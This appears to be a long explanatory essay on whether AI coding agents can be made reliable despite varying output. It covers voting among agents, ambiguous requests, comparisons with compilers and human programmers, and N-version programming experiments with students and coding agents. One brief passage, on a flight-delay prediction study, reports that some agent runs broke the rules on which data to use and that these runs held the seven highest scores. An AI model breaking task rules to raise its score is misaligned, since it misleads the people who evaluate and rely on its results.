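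The paper assumes that the agents' errors are independent and, according to its appendix, calculates the defect rates from the 5% figure using the binomial formula. Meyerson and colleagues, by contrast, checked the actual moves. The paper's result for 13 agents is also wrong. The formula gives about one defect per million, not the 3.4 reported, though that would still meet the standard.

A larger problem is that Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. At that level, their equation for correlated errors, in which all the agents fail together some of the time, gives about 4,000 defects per million, about 12 times better than a single agent. They say the design tolerates a correlation of up to about 0.99, but the formula behind that number gives one minus the tolerable correlation. Solving the equation correctly for 13 agents gives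 a limit of only about 0.00005.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that copied the hardware arrangement of three circuits and a voter, using three language models in place of the circuits. The models read the hazard codes for nine chemicals from images of web pages. On the seven chemicals with more than one code, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, the middle one failed 7 times in 69, and the weakest failed 30 times in 70. The vote failed once in 70, so it was more reliable than the two weaker models but no better than the best one alone. Unlike three copies of a circuit, three models may not be about equally good, and two bad ones can outvote a good one. The team also calculated that a voter that erred 5% of the time would remove most of the vote's advantage over the middle model. An error rate that high is a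 real possibility when a model or a tired reviewer picks the answer.

*Ranking with Agents* (Gasquez, 2025) reports a similar result for a tool that asks several agents which of two items should rank higher and combines their votes. The task was to rank ten Wikipedia articles by page views, with 1 a perfect score and 0 no better than chance. Three small agents scored 0.2 and ten scored 0.15. Two single models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus, scored 0.33 and 0.28, though several others scored below zero. With ten articles, the gap between 0.2 and 0.33 amounts to three of the 45 possible pairs, so the test can't rank the methods reliably, but it gives no sign that ten agents are better than three.

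### Voting on real code

Nobody appears to have used MAKER on a real code base yet. The nearest work has several agents try to fix the same bug and then combines or chooses among their patches. It mostly uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes tests the agent never saw.

Whole patches seldom match word for word, but agents can agree on something coarser, such as where the problem is. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 350 tasks that at least two models had solved. In every case the successful patches changed at least one function in common, and in 93.7% they changed exactly the same functions. Telling GPT-5 which files at least three of six models had opened, as a hint about where to look, raised its success rate by three percentage points. This gain is modest, and a patch may well edit the right function and still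 be wrong.

Running an agent many times also helps less than it seems to. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), a small model wrote eight patches for every task. One common score counts a task as solved if any of the eight passes the hidden tests. A developer has to pick one patch without those tests, and would match that score only by always picking a passing patch when there is one.

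*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how much of that potential a real system can capture. The system, PatchFusion, combines patches from different coding agents by fixed rules. Of the 500 tasks, the best single agent solved 396, and 443 were solved by at least one agent. PatchFusion solved 426, so it recovered 30 of the 47 tasks that the best agent missed but another solved. On a multilingual set of 300 tasks, PatchFusion solved 236 and the best single model solved 218, while 263 were solved by at least one model.

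These gains are useful, but far smaller than the thirtyfold improvement that voting among three circuits can bring. PatchFusion reduced failures on SWE-bench Verified by a little under a third, from 104 to 74. For 57 of the tasks, none of the agents had produced a correct patch to choose.

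## The case that program errors are not like bit errors

Critics of the hardware comparison argue that memory only has to return the bits the computer stored, while a coding agent has to work out what somebody wanted. Most requests to a programmer, unlike the tasks in SWE-bench, come without hidden tests to settle whether the result is right. The critics add that a mistake in a program stays there until someone removes it, and that agents lack the guarantee that lets programmers trust compilers.

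### Requests with no defined right answer

Even the request to fix the shop's double tax charge is incomplete. It doesn't specify whether the agent should refund customers who have already paid the tax twice, and two careful programmers could reasonably disagree about that.

*Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of slides from the University of Texas, shows what a vote does in such a case. The task is to write a rate limiter, a program that stops any one client from making too many requests. Each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time, up to a maximum. If the client has enough tokens for a request, the program allows it and subtracts the number required. Otherwise it refuses the request and reports how long to wait.

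Suppose a request needs 10 tokens and the maximum balance is 5. A program could sensibly treat the request as invalid and raise an error, or refuse it in the usual way and report an infinite wait. Both fit the description. When six agents, built on four different models, wrote the program, five of them reported a finite wait, so the client would come back later for a request that could never succeed. All six also allowed requests that need zero tokens. The intended program rejects those requests and signals that clients should never retry a request that is too large. Voting would have chosen the unwanted behavior 5–1 for oversized requests and 6–0 for zero-token requests, because a vote selects the agents' most common interpretation, and the description didn't specify which interpretation was wanted.

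Developers can still use repeated runs to find unclear requests. If several agents build different things from one request, the request was probably unclear, and a person can then decide what to build. In *Claude Is Not a Compiler*, Bleecher Snyder (2026) describes doing this at exe.dev, which rents out virtual machines. The company needed its own server for translating domain names into network addresses, with copies in several regions. Several agents each built the entire system, and new agents compared the results. Bleecher Snyder found it "shocking" how many important decisions the agents had made without asking, each in its own way.

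One of these decisions was about keeping the copies up to date. Each copy asks for all entries after the last one it has, which fails if the main database has been rolled back to an earlier state. The agents noticed the problem but solved it in very different ways. Bleecher Snyder chose a solution, added it to the written guidance, and repeated the whole process twice before building the version to keep.

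This method finds only the ambiguities on which agents disagree. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, reworded programming tasks to make them ambiguous. For example, removing duplicates from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 could mean keeping one of each number, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 5. On one set of tasks, two programs that GPT-4 wrote for the same request gave different test results 14% of the time when the request was clear and 28% when it was ambiguous. Ambiguity doubled the disagreement, but most pairs still agreed. (GPT-4 dates from 2023.)

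Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested three newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. One task asked for the maximum value in a list of numbers and text. Claude's programs returned the largest number every time, which is a reasonable reading, but the task's tests expected the largest whole number. They then reworded such tasks to be deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and had each model write ten programs per task. All ten programs behaved identically and were wrong on 23% to 55% of the reworded tasks, compared with 10% to 16% with the original wording.

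Ten matching runs are weak evidence even about what the model might write next. A reading that the model produces a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of not appearing in ten runs (0.75^10 ≈ 0.06). To be 95% confident that other readings make up less than 1% of the model's output, a developer would need about 300 matching runs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for a set of 378 small tasks, compared with $1.30 for one run of each. No number of runs will reveal a reading that the model never produces.

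In simulated conversations, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs gave different results, and another model that had the intended program answered. This raised its success rate on ambiguous tasks from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% with the original wording. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, its first programs were all wrong in the same way, so it asked no questions.

Sometimes the request contains enough information to catch the mistake. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), all 20 programs that one model wrote for a request implemented the wrong interpretation, even though the request included an example of the right one. Running the programs on that example would have exposed the error.

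The Texas slides recommend a method that doesn't rely on disagreement. Before writing code, an agent lists the kinds of input the program might receive and the possible responses, and a person chooses among them. But *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) points out that nobody can know all the small design decisions in a large system in advance. The blog Haskell for all adds that a description detailed enough to settle them all would have to be as precise as code. Some decisions therefore have to be made during the work, and the agent will make any that a person doesn't.

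### Mistakes that stay in the program

A bit flipped by a passing particle is a transient error, but a coding mistake that reaches production is a design fault, a mistake in the program itself that causes the same failure whenever the same input recurs. If the agent's tax fix mishandles orders in a foreign currency, every such order will be wrong on every server. Restarting the program would not correct the error, and neither would running three copies and taking the majority result, because all three would compute the same wrong total.

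Running the agent again may produce a correct program, but a developer will ask for a second attempt only if something shows the first was wrong.

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 essay from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a developer who asked Claude for help when the firm's plagiarism detector crashed on their machine. Claude blamed a recursive function, rewrote it, and submitted a long pull request. The crash stopped, but the tool now found nothing. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which macOS treats as the same name by default. The tool's existing tests failed on the new version, so an ordinary check caught the mistake, as defenders of the hardware comparison would expect. Without those tests, the rewrite could easily have been mistaken for a fix. The reviewer, who had written the original function, at first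 found Claude's explanation plausible.

Developers can at least reproduce lasting faults and remove them for good, while memory chips keep flipping bits. Regehr (2026) used two of his research group's compiler-testing tools on a C compiler that Claude had written. In early tests, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 randomly generated programs with one tool and 5 of 101 with the other. Regehr then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix 11 bugs, and about 200,000 new tests with each tool found no more wrong results. He expects that bugs remain in features the tools don't cover.

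This worked because Codex could compare its output with that of two established compilers, so the right output was always known. The shop has no second, trusted version of its tax code to use for such a comparison.

### What compilers guarantee

Trail of Bits also disputes the claim that coding agents are the next step after compilers. People at a conference had compared resistance to agents with programmers' early resistance to C, which gave them less control than assembly language. Trail of Bits replies that every earlier step, from assembly to C to Python, preserved the program's meaning. A compiler can carry out an addition in different ways, but if it does something other than add, it has a bug. Programmers can therefore build large systems from parts with fixed meanings without checking the machine code. The instruction "Add error handling to this function", by contrast, could mean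 checking the inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log, and a model may do a different one each time.

The essay's next example is less convincing. Trail of Bits asked three models to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to an integer, and all three gave the same obvious answer. The firm objects that this changed the meaning, because C integers have a maximum size and Python's don't. But C leaves the result undefined when a sum exceeds the maximum, and the Python version matches the C version everywhere else. The C code doesn't show whether the original programmer relied on what one particular compiler did at the limit, so neither the models nor another C compiler could have accounted for it.

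Compilers differ from coding agents because a specification defines what a compiled program must do, not because their output is repeatable. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* (isaacvando.pages.dev) describes a hypothetical compiler that picks at random which of the processor's registers to use. Its output would vary, but it would be just as useful, because the program would still do what the source code specifies. The Java language has an 892-page specification of what its programs will do, and prompts have nothing similar. If a compiled program breaks the specification, someone can fix the compiler, but when an agent misreads a prompt, there may be no bug in the tool to fix.

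Tomassetti's *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* makes a similar comparison with code generators, ordinary programs that write repetitive code. Developers can fix a generator's mistake once, so the generator becomes more reliable over time, whereas a language model needs supervision every time. A one-sentence instruction about which data to keep in memory might produce thousands of lines of code, and a person then has to check whether they match it. The prompt may also omit things everyone on the team knows, such as whether the change is for a demonstration that afternoon or for a component that has to last twenty years.

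Tomassetti would have the agent write a short, precise description in a language designed for the subject. A person would review the description, and an ordinary generator would turn it into code. This would restore the compiler's guarantee for the last step, but someone would still have to check that the description matched what people wanted. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman (2026) call an agent a "flaky compiler" in *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era*, but with some enthusiasm. They want beginners to learn to specify programs and take responsibility for the results.

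Haldar answers in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that he was comparing models to compilers as a step up in abstraction, and never meant that they share every property. That is fair, but programmers stopped reading machine code because they could trust the translation. A step up in abstraction alone doesn't give them a reason to stop reading an agent's code.

### Compilers have bugs too

Another reply is that compilers also make mistakes, and agents have recently found many of them. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on agents that read the source code of LLVM, the toolkit behind several widely used compilers. With 50 running at a time, the agents reported a bug every four minutes in the part that produces code for AMD's graphics processors, and almost two a minute in the part for ordinary x86 processors. The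 hundreds of plausible bugs included many miscompiles, in which the compiler produces, without warning, a program that behaves differently from its source code.

Some of the reports were wrong, and Lebar had gone through only about a fifth of the x86 ones when he wrote. But the first 30 or so included a serious bug. An atomic store writes a value in one step, so that no other part of the program can see it half-written. LLVM could turn an atomic store into two ordinary ones. Lebar thinks this would be harmless 99% of the time and corrupt data the other 1%. The corruption would look much like a processor fault to the people running the program.

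Other compilers have similar problems. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that a study by Anthropic found a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it, an error Rust's compiler is supposed to prevent.

These findings show that programmers already depend on imperfect translation, but they don't show that compilers are as error-prone as agents. Lebar doubted that the AMD code was especially buggy. In an earlier post, *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii wrote that "LLVM is not a very buggy compiler" and that the vast majority of its optimizations are correct.

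Compiler developers can also usually say which rule a bug breaks. *#666, October 5th 2026*, an issue of the newsletter LLVM Weekly (Bradbury, 2026), describes a discussion of the "freeze" instruction, which should turn an undefined value into a single fixed one. On several kinds of processor, different parts of a program could read different values after a freeze, which had caused "a long history of miscompiles". The correct behavior was clear, even though the compiler had been getting it wrong for years. By contrast, an agent that fixes the tax charge without refunding anyone hasn't broken any written rule.

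### Programmers misread requests too

Compilers never turned a customer's request into code in the first place. Programmers did, and they misread requests as well, so they may be the fairer comparison. Trail of Bits accepts this standard. It would like models to make fewer mistakes than people do, and judged in December 2025 that they were "not even close". It gave no measurements, and models have improved a great deal since. (How much programmers' own work varies belongs to a separate argument about non-determinism.)

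If programmers are the right comparison, agents shouldn't be rejected for lacking a compiler's guarantee. But programmers also ask people what they want and remember why earlier decisions were made. An agent can ask only if it recognizes what it doesn't know. The older models that Yang and colleagues tested were poor at this, and about half of the requests the models flagged as ambiguous were clear.

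In *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?*, Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a further reason for caution among experienced developers. They willingly use coding assistants but hesitate to let agents do all the work. They know that software can run and still be unfit for production, and nobody yet has long experience with systems built this way.

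Thoughtworks had a group of engineers and product staff spend a week building an airline application, with agents writing all the code. The group estimated that it spent two-thirds of its time at a whiteboard, working out what the software should do and how to divide it up, and the rest on the harness. Adding more agents and having them vote would not have replaced the whiteboard work.

The application ran, but its build, the automated process that assembles and tests the code, often failed. Laycock worries that people stop paying attention to a build that is always failing, and then can't trust it when it passes. The experiment was meant to push agents to their limits, so a more cautious team might have done better. Thoughtworks was still trying to find out whether too many agents had been changing the code at once or the application needed clearer divisions between its parts.

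## The case that non-determinism is the wrong thing to worry about

Some developers think that both sides of this argument pay too much attention to non-determinism. They judge an agent by whether the finished program is correct, and many different programs can be correct. Someone who asks for the tax fix wants customers to pay tax once, and may not care which of several files the agent changed.

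Sklar (2026), who manages production infrastructure, describes in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* how he came to this view. He used to consider varying output a severe limitation, because an unpredictable tool seemed unfit for building systems that need exact calculations. He now thinks the result has to be exact but the way of reaching it can vary, since developers have always built working applications in very different languages and frameworks.

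### A repeatable model would repeat its mistakes

*Nondeterminism's not the problem*, the isaacvando.pages.dev essay with the example of a compiler that chooses registers at random, also considers the reverse case, a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt. It describes a script that asked a small Llama model for a one-sentence story about a broken robot, first at temperature zero and then with a fixed seed. The two settings produced different stories, but each produced the same story on every run. These settings don't guarantee identical output, but the essay argues that developers would have to review the model's code even if they did, because a fully deterministic model would be "just as untrustworthy and unreliable".

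Trail of Bits, one of the critics, comes close to agreeing. It says the comparison with compilers overlooks the difference in determinism, but its argument then depends on preserving meaning rather than on repeatable output.

Some experimental evidence supports this too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both. Scores still varied from run to run at temperature zero, so the setting reduced DeepSWE-preview's successes by about a third without making either model repeatable. A fixed seed, where a provider offers one, might avoid that loss.

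Consistency is also a poor guide to quality. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on research and customer-service tasks, running each model five times per task. If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04, while one that fails all five gets a perfect 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

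But Rabanser and colleagues think consistency is valuable in its own right. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time, but only one always succeeds on the same tasks. Users can learn which tasks those are and give that agent nothing else, whereas the other agent might fail at any task on any day. This is a good reply to the claim that a deterministic model would be just as untrustworthy, at least for recurring work such as sorting support tickets. It applies less to coding, where most requests are new and users haven't yet learned whether the agent can handle them.

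### Fixed code from a varying process

Once a developer saves an agent's program, it stops varying, and people can check it no matter how it was written. This is a reason to keep the code and not just the prompt that produced it. Martin Fowler, chief scientist at Thoughtworks, writes in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but he can't store his prompts and expect the same behavior each time. Some people predict that programmers will write only descriptions and let a model regenerate the code whenever they need it. Non-determinism would then matter a great deal, because each regeneration could produce a program that nobody had checked.

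Aviation standards make a similar distinction between tools whose output engineers check and tools whose output they trust. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, the rules on qualifying a tool apply when engineers use its output to meet a safety objective without verifying it.

The argument therefore depends on someone checking the code, and people may not keep up. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, lists the main findings of a Thoughtworks report on a retreat about the future of software development. The first is that the bottleneck has moved from code generation to verification.

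### Programmers and other engineers

Human programmers don't produce the same result every time either. For *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus invited 81 companies to bid on one specification and followed four that each built the whole system. Sjøberg (2016) reports that the price varied by a factor of six. Price was not a reliable guide to quality, as one cheap company delivered a system that was easy to maintain because it had little code.

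This shows that customers already live with a lot of variation, but it compares four companies, which is more like comparing four different models than running one model four times. It also doesn't show that agents' variation is equally harmless. Two programmers may write different code and both get the tax right, while two runs of an agent may differ because one of them is wrong. (How often people's own code is wrong matters more for that comparison.)

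Fowler (2025) observes in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* that engineers in other fields plan for variation. Structural engineers allow for factors they can't measure, and process engineers allow for workers who forget things. Software engineering has been unusual in relying on deterministic machines, and he suggests that with language models, software engineers may have to work with non-determinism too.

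In an interview for The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AI will change software engineering*, Fowler gave the example of his wife, a structural engineer. She mostly knows the properties of wood, concrete and steel, but she plans for the worst case and adds more margin than the calculations require. Fowler thinks software developers need to work out similar tolerances for non-determinism and not "skate too close to the edge". He expects that some will anyway, and that there will be noticeable crashes, particularly in security.

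Fowler offers this as a way of thinking and doesn't say how to calculate a tolerance for software, which may be hard. A beam that is slightly weaker than planned still holds if the engineer has left a margin, but one wrong character can make a program fail completely, and there is no obvious way to make code 50% stronger than necessary. Developers can more easily leave a margin around the program, for example by limiting what it can access or how many customers a new version reaches at first.

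### Using disagreement to find errors

Fowler also recommends asking a model the same question more than once and comparing the answers. If the answer is a number, he recommends asking at least three times or, better, asking for code to calculate it, also more than once.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of difference in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They had 16 models each write ten programs for every task in two sets of short Python exercises, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164 tasks). For each task, they generated 1,000 inputs by altering the test inputs, ran two of a model's programs, chosen at random, on each input, and counted how often the outputs differed. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that the two outputs differ.

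Incoherence sets a minimum for the error rate. If an input has only one right output, two programs can give different outputs only when at least one of them is wrong. Let E be the probability that a program gives a wrong output. The probability that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most E + E, so

incoherence ≤ 2E.

If pairs of programs differ 10% of the time, for example, the programs must be wrong at least 5% of the time on average. A developer can learn this without knowing any of the right answers. But the inequality sets no upper limit on the error rate, because all ten programs could agree on a wrong answer.

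The team tested the method by comparing the programs with a correct solution for each task. Averaged over the models, the programs disagreed with each other on 69% of the MBPP tasks where the team found errors, and on 66% of such tasks in HumanEval. The team also ranked the models by how many tasks showed disagreement and by how many showed errors. The two rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 means identical. That is impressive for a method that needs no correct solutions, but the models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that differ so much are easier to rank.

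In the remaining third of faulty tasks, the programs matched in every comparison, so agreement is only modest evidence that a program is right. On MBPP, an average of 30% of outputs were wrong across all tasks, compared with 19% on tasks with no disagreement. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 10.5% and 4.7%.

Some of these faults were missed by chance, and more programs or more variation would have exposed them. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the method caught 40% of the faulty tasks using two programs per task, 72% using ten and 81% using fifty, but the cost rose from about $9 for ten programs to $44 for fifty. In a separate comparison, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81%. A perfectly repeatable model would write the same program every time it received the same request, so the method would catch nothing.

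Valentin and colleagues' claim that the method never gives a false alarm is true only if each input has one right output. When a request is unclear, like the one for a rate limiter in the Texas slides, two programs can give different outputs without either being faulty.

These were also short exercises, and the evidence from larger projects is weaker. When *Coherence Collapse* used agreement among models to suggest where a bug was, the three-point improvement could have been chance (p = 0.08). Hints based on the known correct patch raised success by only 4.6 points.

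Variation also makes retrying worthwhile. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, in its other harness, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and only 15.5% in all five.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a task where a score could identify the best attempt. Agents edited a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the score measured how often the program ranked a late flight as riskier than a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715. Keeping the best of three attempts typically added 0.008 to the score of a single attempt. The researchers first had to discard runs that broke the rules on which data to use. Only ten of 312 runs broke these rules, but they included the seven highest scores.

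### Where repeatability matters

Engineers need repeatability when they investigate a failure, but they can often get it from a recording, even if the live model isn't deterministic. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes saving each reply from the model and feeding it back while the rest of the software runs again. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), this requires the same task, code and settings, a harness that behaves the same way given the same inputs, and a record of every reply, tool result and scheduling decision that affected the run.

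The tools can still prevent an exact replay. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 70 of 94 recorded coding-agent runs replayed exactly. The others failed mostly because a command printed something that changed each time, such as a random token or the items of an unordered collection. And although a recording can explain a failure, engineers need fresh runs to test whether a new prompt fixes it, because the new prompt will lead to replies that nobody has recorded.

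Auditors may need to know how an agent reached a decision as well as what it decided. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, three times on each of 50 invented problems with financial data. The model reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the problems, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. One record contained a negative price. All three runs ended with a decision to quarantine it, but only one called the tool for alerting a person. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed that difference. The software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read a decision, so the agreement may be partly artificial. Khatchadourian notes that runs that always give the same wrong answer agree perfectly, so an auditor also has to check whether the evidence supports the decision.

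Variation also complicates regression testing, which means checking that a change hasn't made something worse. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right place on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider changed the model without notice. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a test of an agent can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed, so a single failure proves little. The team has to measure a success rate instead. A sample of 100 tickets would easily reveal a fall from 93% to 71%, but small changes require far more runs, because halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number needed.

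In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The results of identical runs typically differed more than the averages of different combinations did. Comparisons based on three runs of each combination picked the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time, and a reliable comparison would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Some newer models may be steadier. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested agents three times on 32 web applications, and Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But three runs give only a rough estimate, and an average over many tasks can be steady even when the results on individual tasks are not.

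Repeatability matters most when an agent acts directly on a live system, because there is no saved program to examine before its actions take effect. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in two. Even if the policy could justify either answer, two customers in the same situation would get different treatment, and the airline might face legal claims. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable working unsupervised.

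Rehearsal also provides less assurance for these agents. After repairing a copy of a database, an agent may issue different commands on the real one. Deterministic inference wouldn't fully solve this, because the real database will contain different data and the model will therefore respond to different text. Sklar recommends having agents write ordinary programs for such operations and then call them. An engineer can test a repair program on the copy and allow the agent to run only that program on the live database. The agent might still run it at the wrong time or on the wrong table, but it could no longer improvise the repair.

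## Whether agents make the same mistakes

Voting, comparing runs and retrying all rely on a second attempt getting right what the first got wrong. Three copies of a circuit usually meet this condition. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* attributes the success of redundant hardware to parts wearing out independently, and warns that redundancy won't necessarily work for software, because separately written programs may share design faults.

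Now that agents have made extra versions cheap, researchers have begun to measure again how often this happens.

### How separate work can fail together

Supporters of N-version programming hoped that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why they can still make the same mistakes even if they never communicate.

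Their model starts with all the programs that a population of programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. For a coding agent, the population is everything the agent might write for the same request, and θ is the share of runs that fail. If someone picks two programs separately and at random, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

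P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. So two programs written separately can still fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are harder than others.

The effect on a vote can be severe. Suppose that 5% of tasks are hard for an agent and it fails them in 90% of runs, but it fails the other 95% in only 1% of runs.

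| | Hard tasks | Other tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run fails | 90% | 1% | 5.45% |
| A vote of three fails | 97.2% | 0.03% | 4.9% |

If errors were independent, a vote of three would fail only 0.86% of the time. The real vote removes nearly all the failures on ordinary tasks, but those were a small part of the total. It makes results on hard tasks slightly worse, because the wrong runs outvote the occasional right one. Adding runs doesn't help, since a vote of five fails 4.96% of the time and the failure rate approaches 5% with larger votes. A reliable test would help much more than extra votes, because ten runs on a hard task have a 65% chance of producing at least one right answer that the test could identify.

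The agent's 5.45% failure rate alone is not enough to tell which of these figures to expect. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the variance is hard to estimate in practice, so the model mostly explains why redundancy helps less than expected and seldom predicts how much less.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂, and the formula becomes

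P(both fail) = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. In the example, two runs of the same agent both fail on 4.1% of tasks. If a second agent were just as good but had an entirely different 5% of hard tasks, both would fail on only 0.1%, compared with 0.3% if their failures were independent. Using different models, languages or people is therefore worthwhile to the extent that it leads to failures on different tasks.

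### Twenty-seven students and one specification

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and gave each finished program its own set of 200 random acceptance tests so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

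Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, but on some inputs eight programs failed at once. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected if failures had been independent. The students also largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

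Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment's "casual programming process", its acceptance tests and the small size of the program. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams had produced only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

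Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence, and counting identical faults isn't enough to show it, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. A programmer with more than ten years of professional experience had made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of their critics had taken part, that also rejected independence.

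They had claimed only that calculations which assume independence may be far too optimistic, not that voting was useless. According to the reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a vote of three failed on about 40. That is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only one or two inputs per million.

The critics may have been partly right about process. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure greatly reduced joint failures. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming failures are independent at the extremely low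 failure rates the most critical software needs.

### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of the students. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models running in five harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

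Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent. That ratio understates the correlation, because one very unreliable program accounts for most of the expected overlap. Among the Pascal programs alone, about three joint failures would be expected, and there were 419.

Nearly all of these came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't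 fit.

Programs often shared mistakes even when the model, the harness or the language differed. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs were written in different languages. However, none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed on any input, so the mistake wasn't universal. The students in 1986 also made many of their shared mistakes in the geometry.

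In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) recalls Knight and Leveson's explanation that the students made the same oversights because they had been taught in much the same way. He suspects that language models may have a similar weakness. This is plausible because the models have learned from overlapping collections of text and code, but Ron and colleagues didn't trace the mistake to anything in the models' training.

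The researchers also tested voting with every possible group of three programs, 17,296 groups in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. They call this the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is useful.

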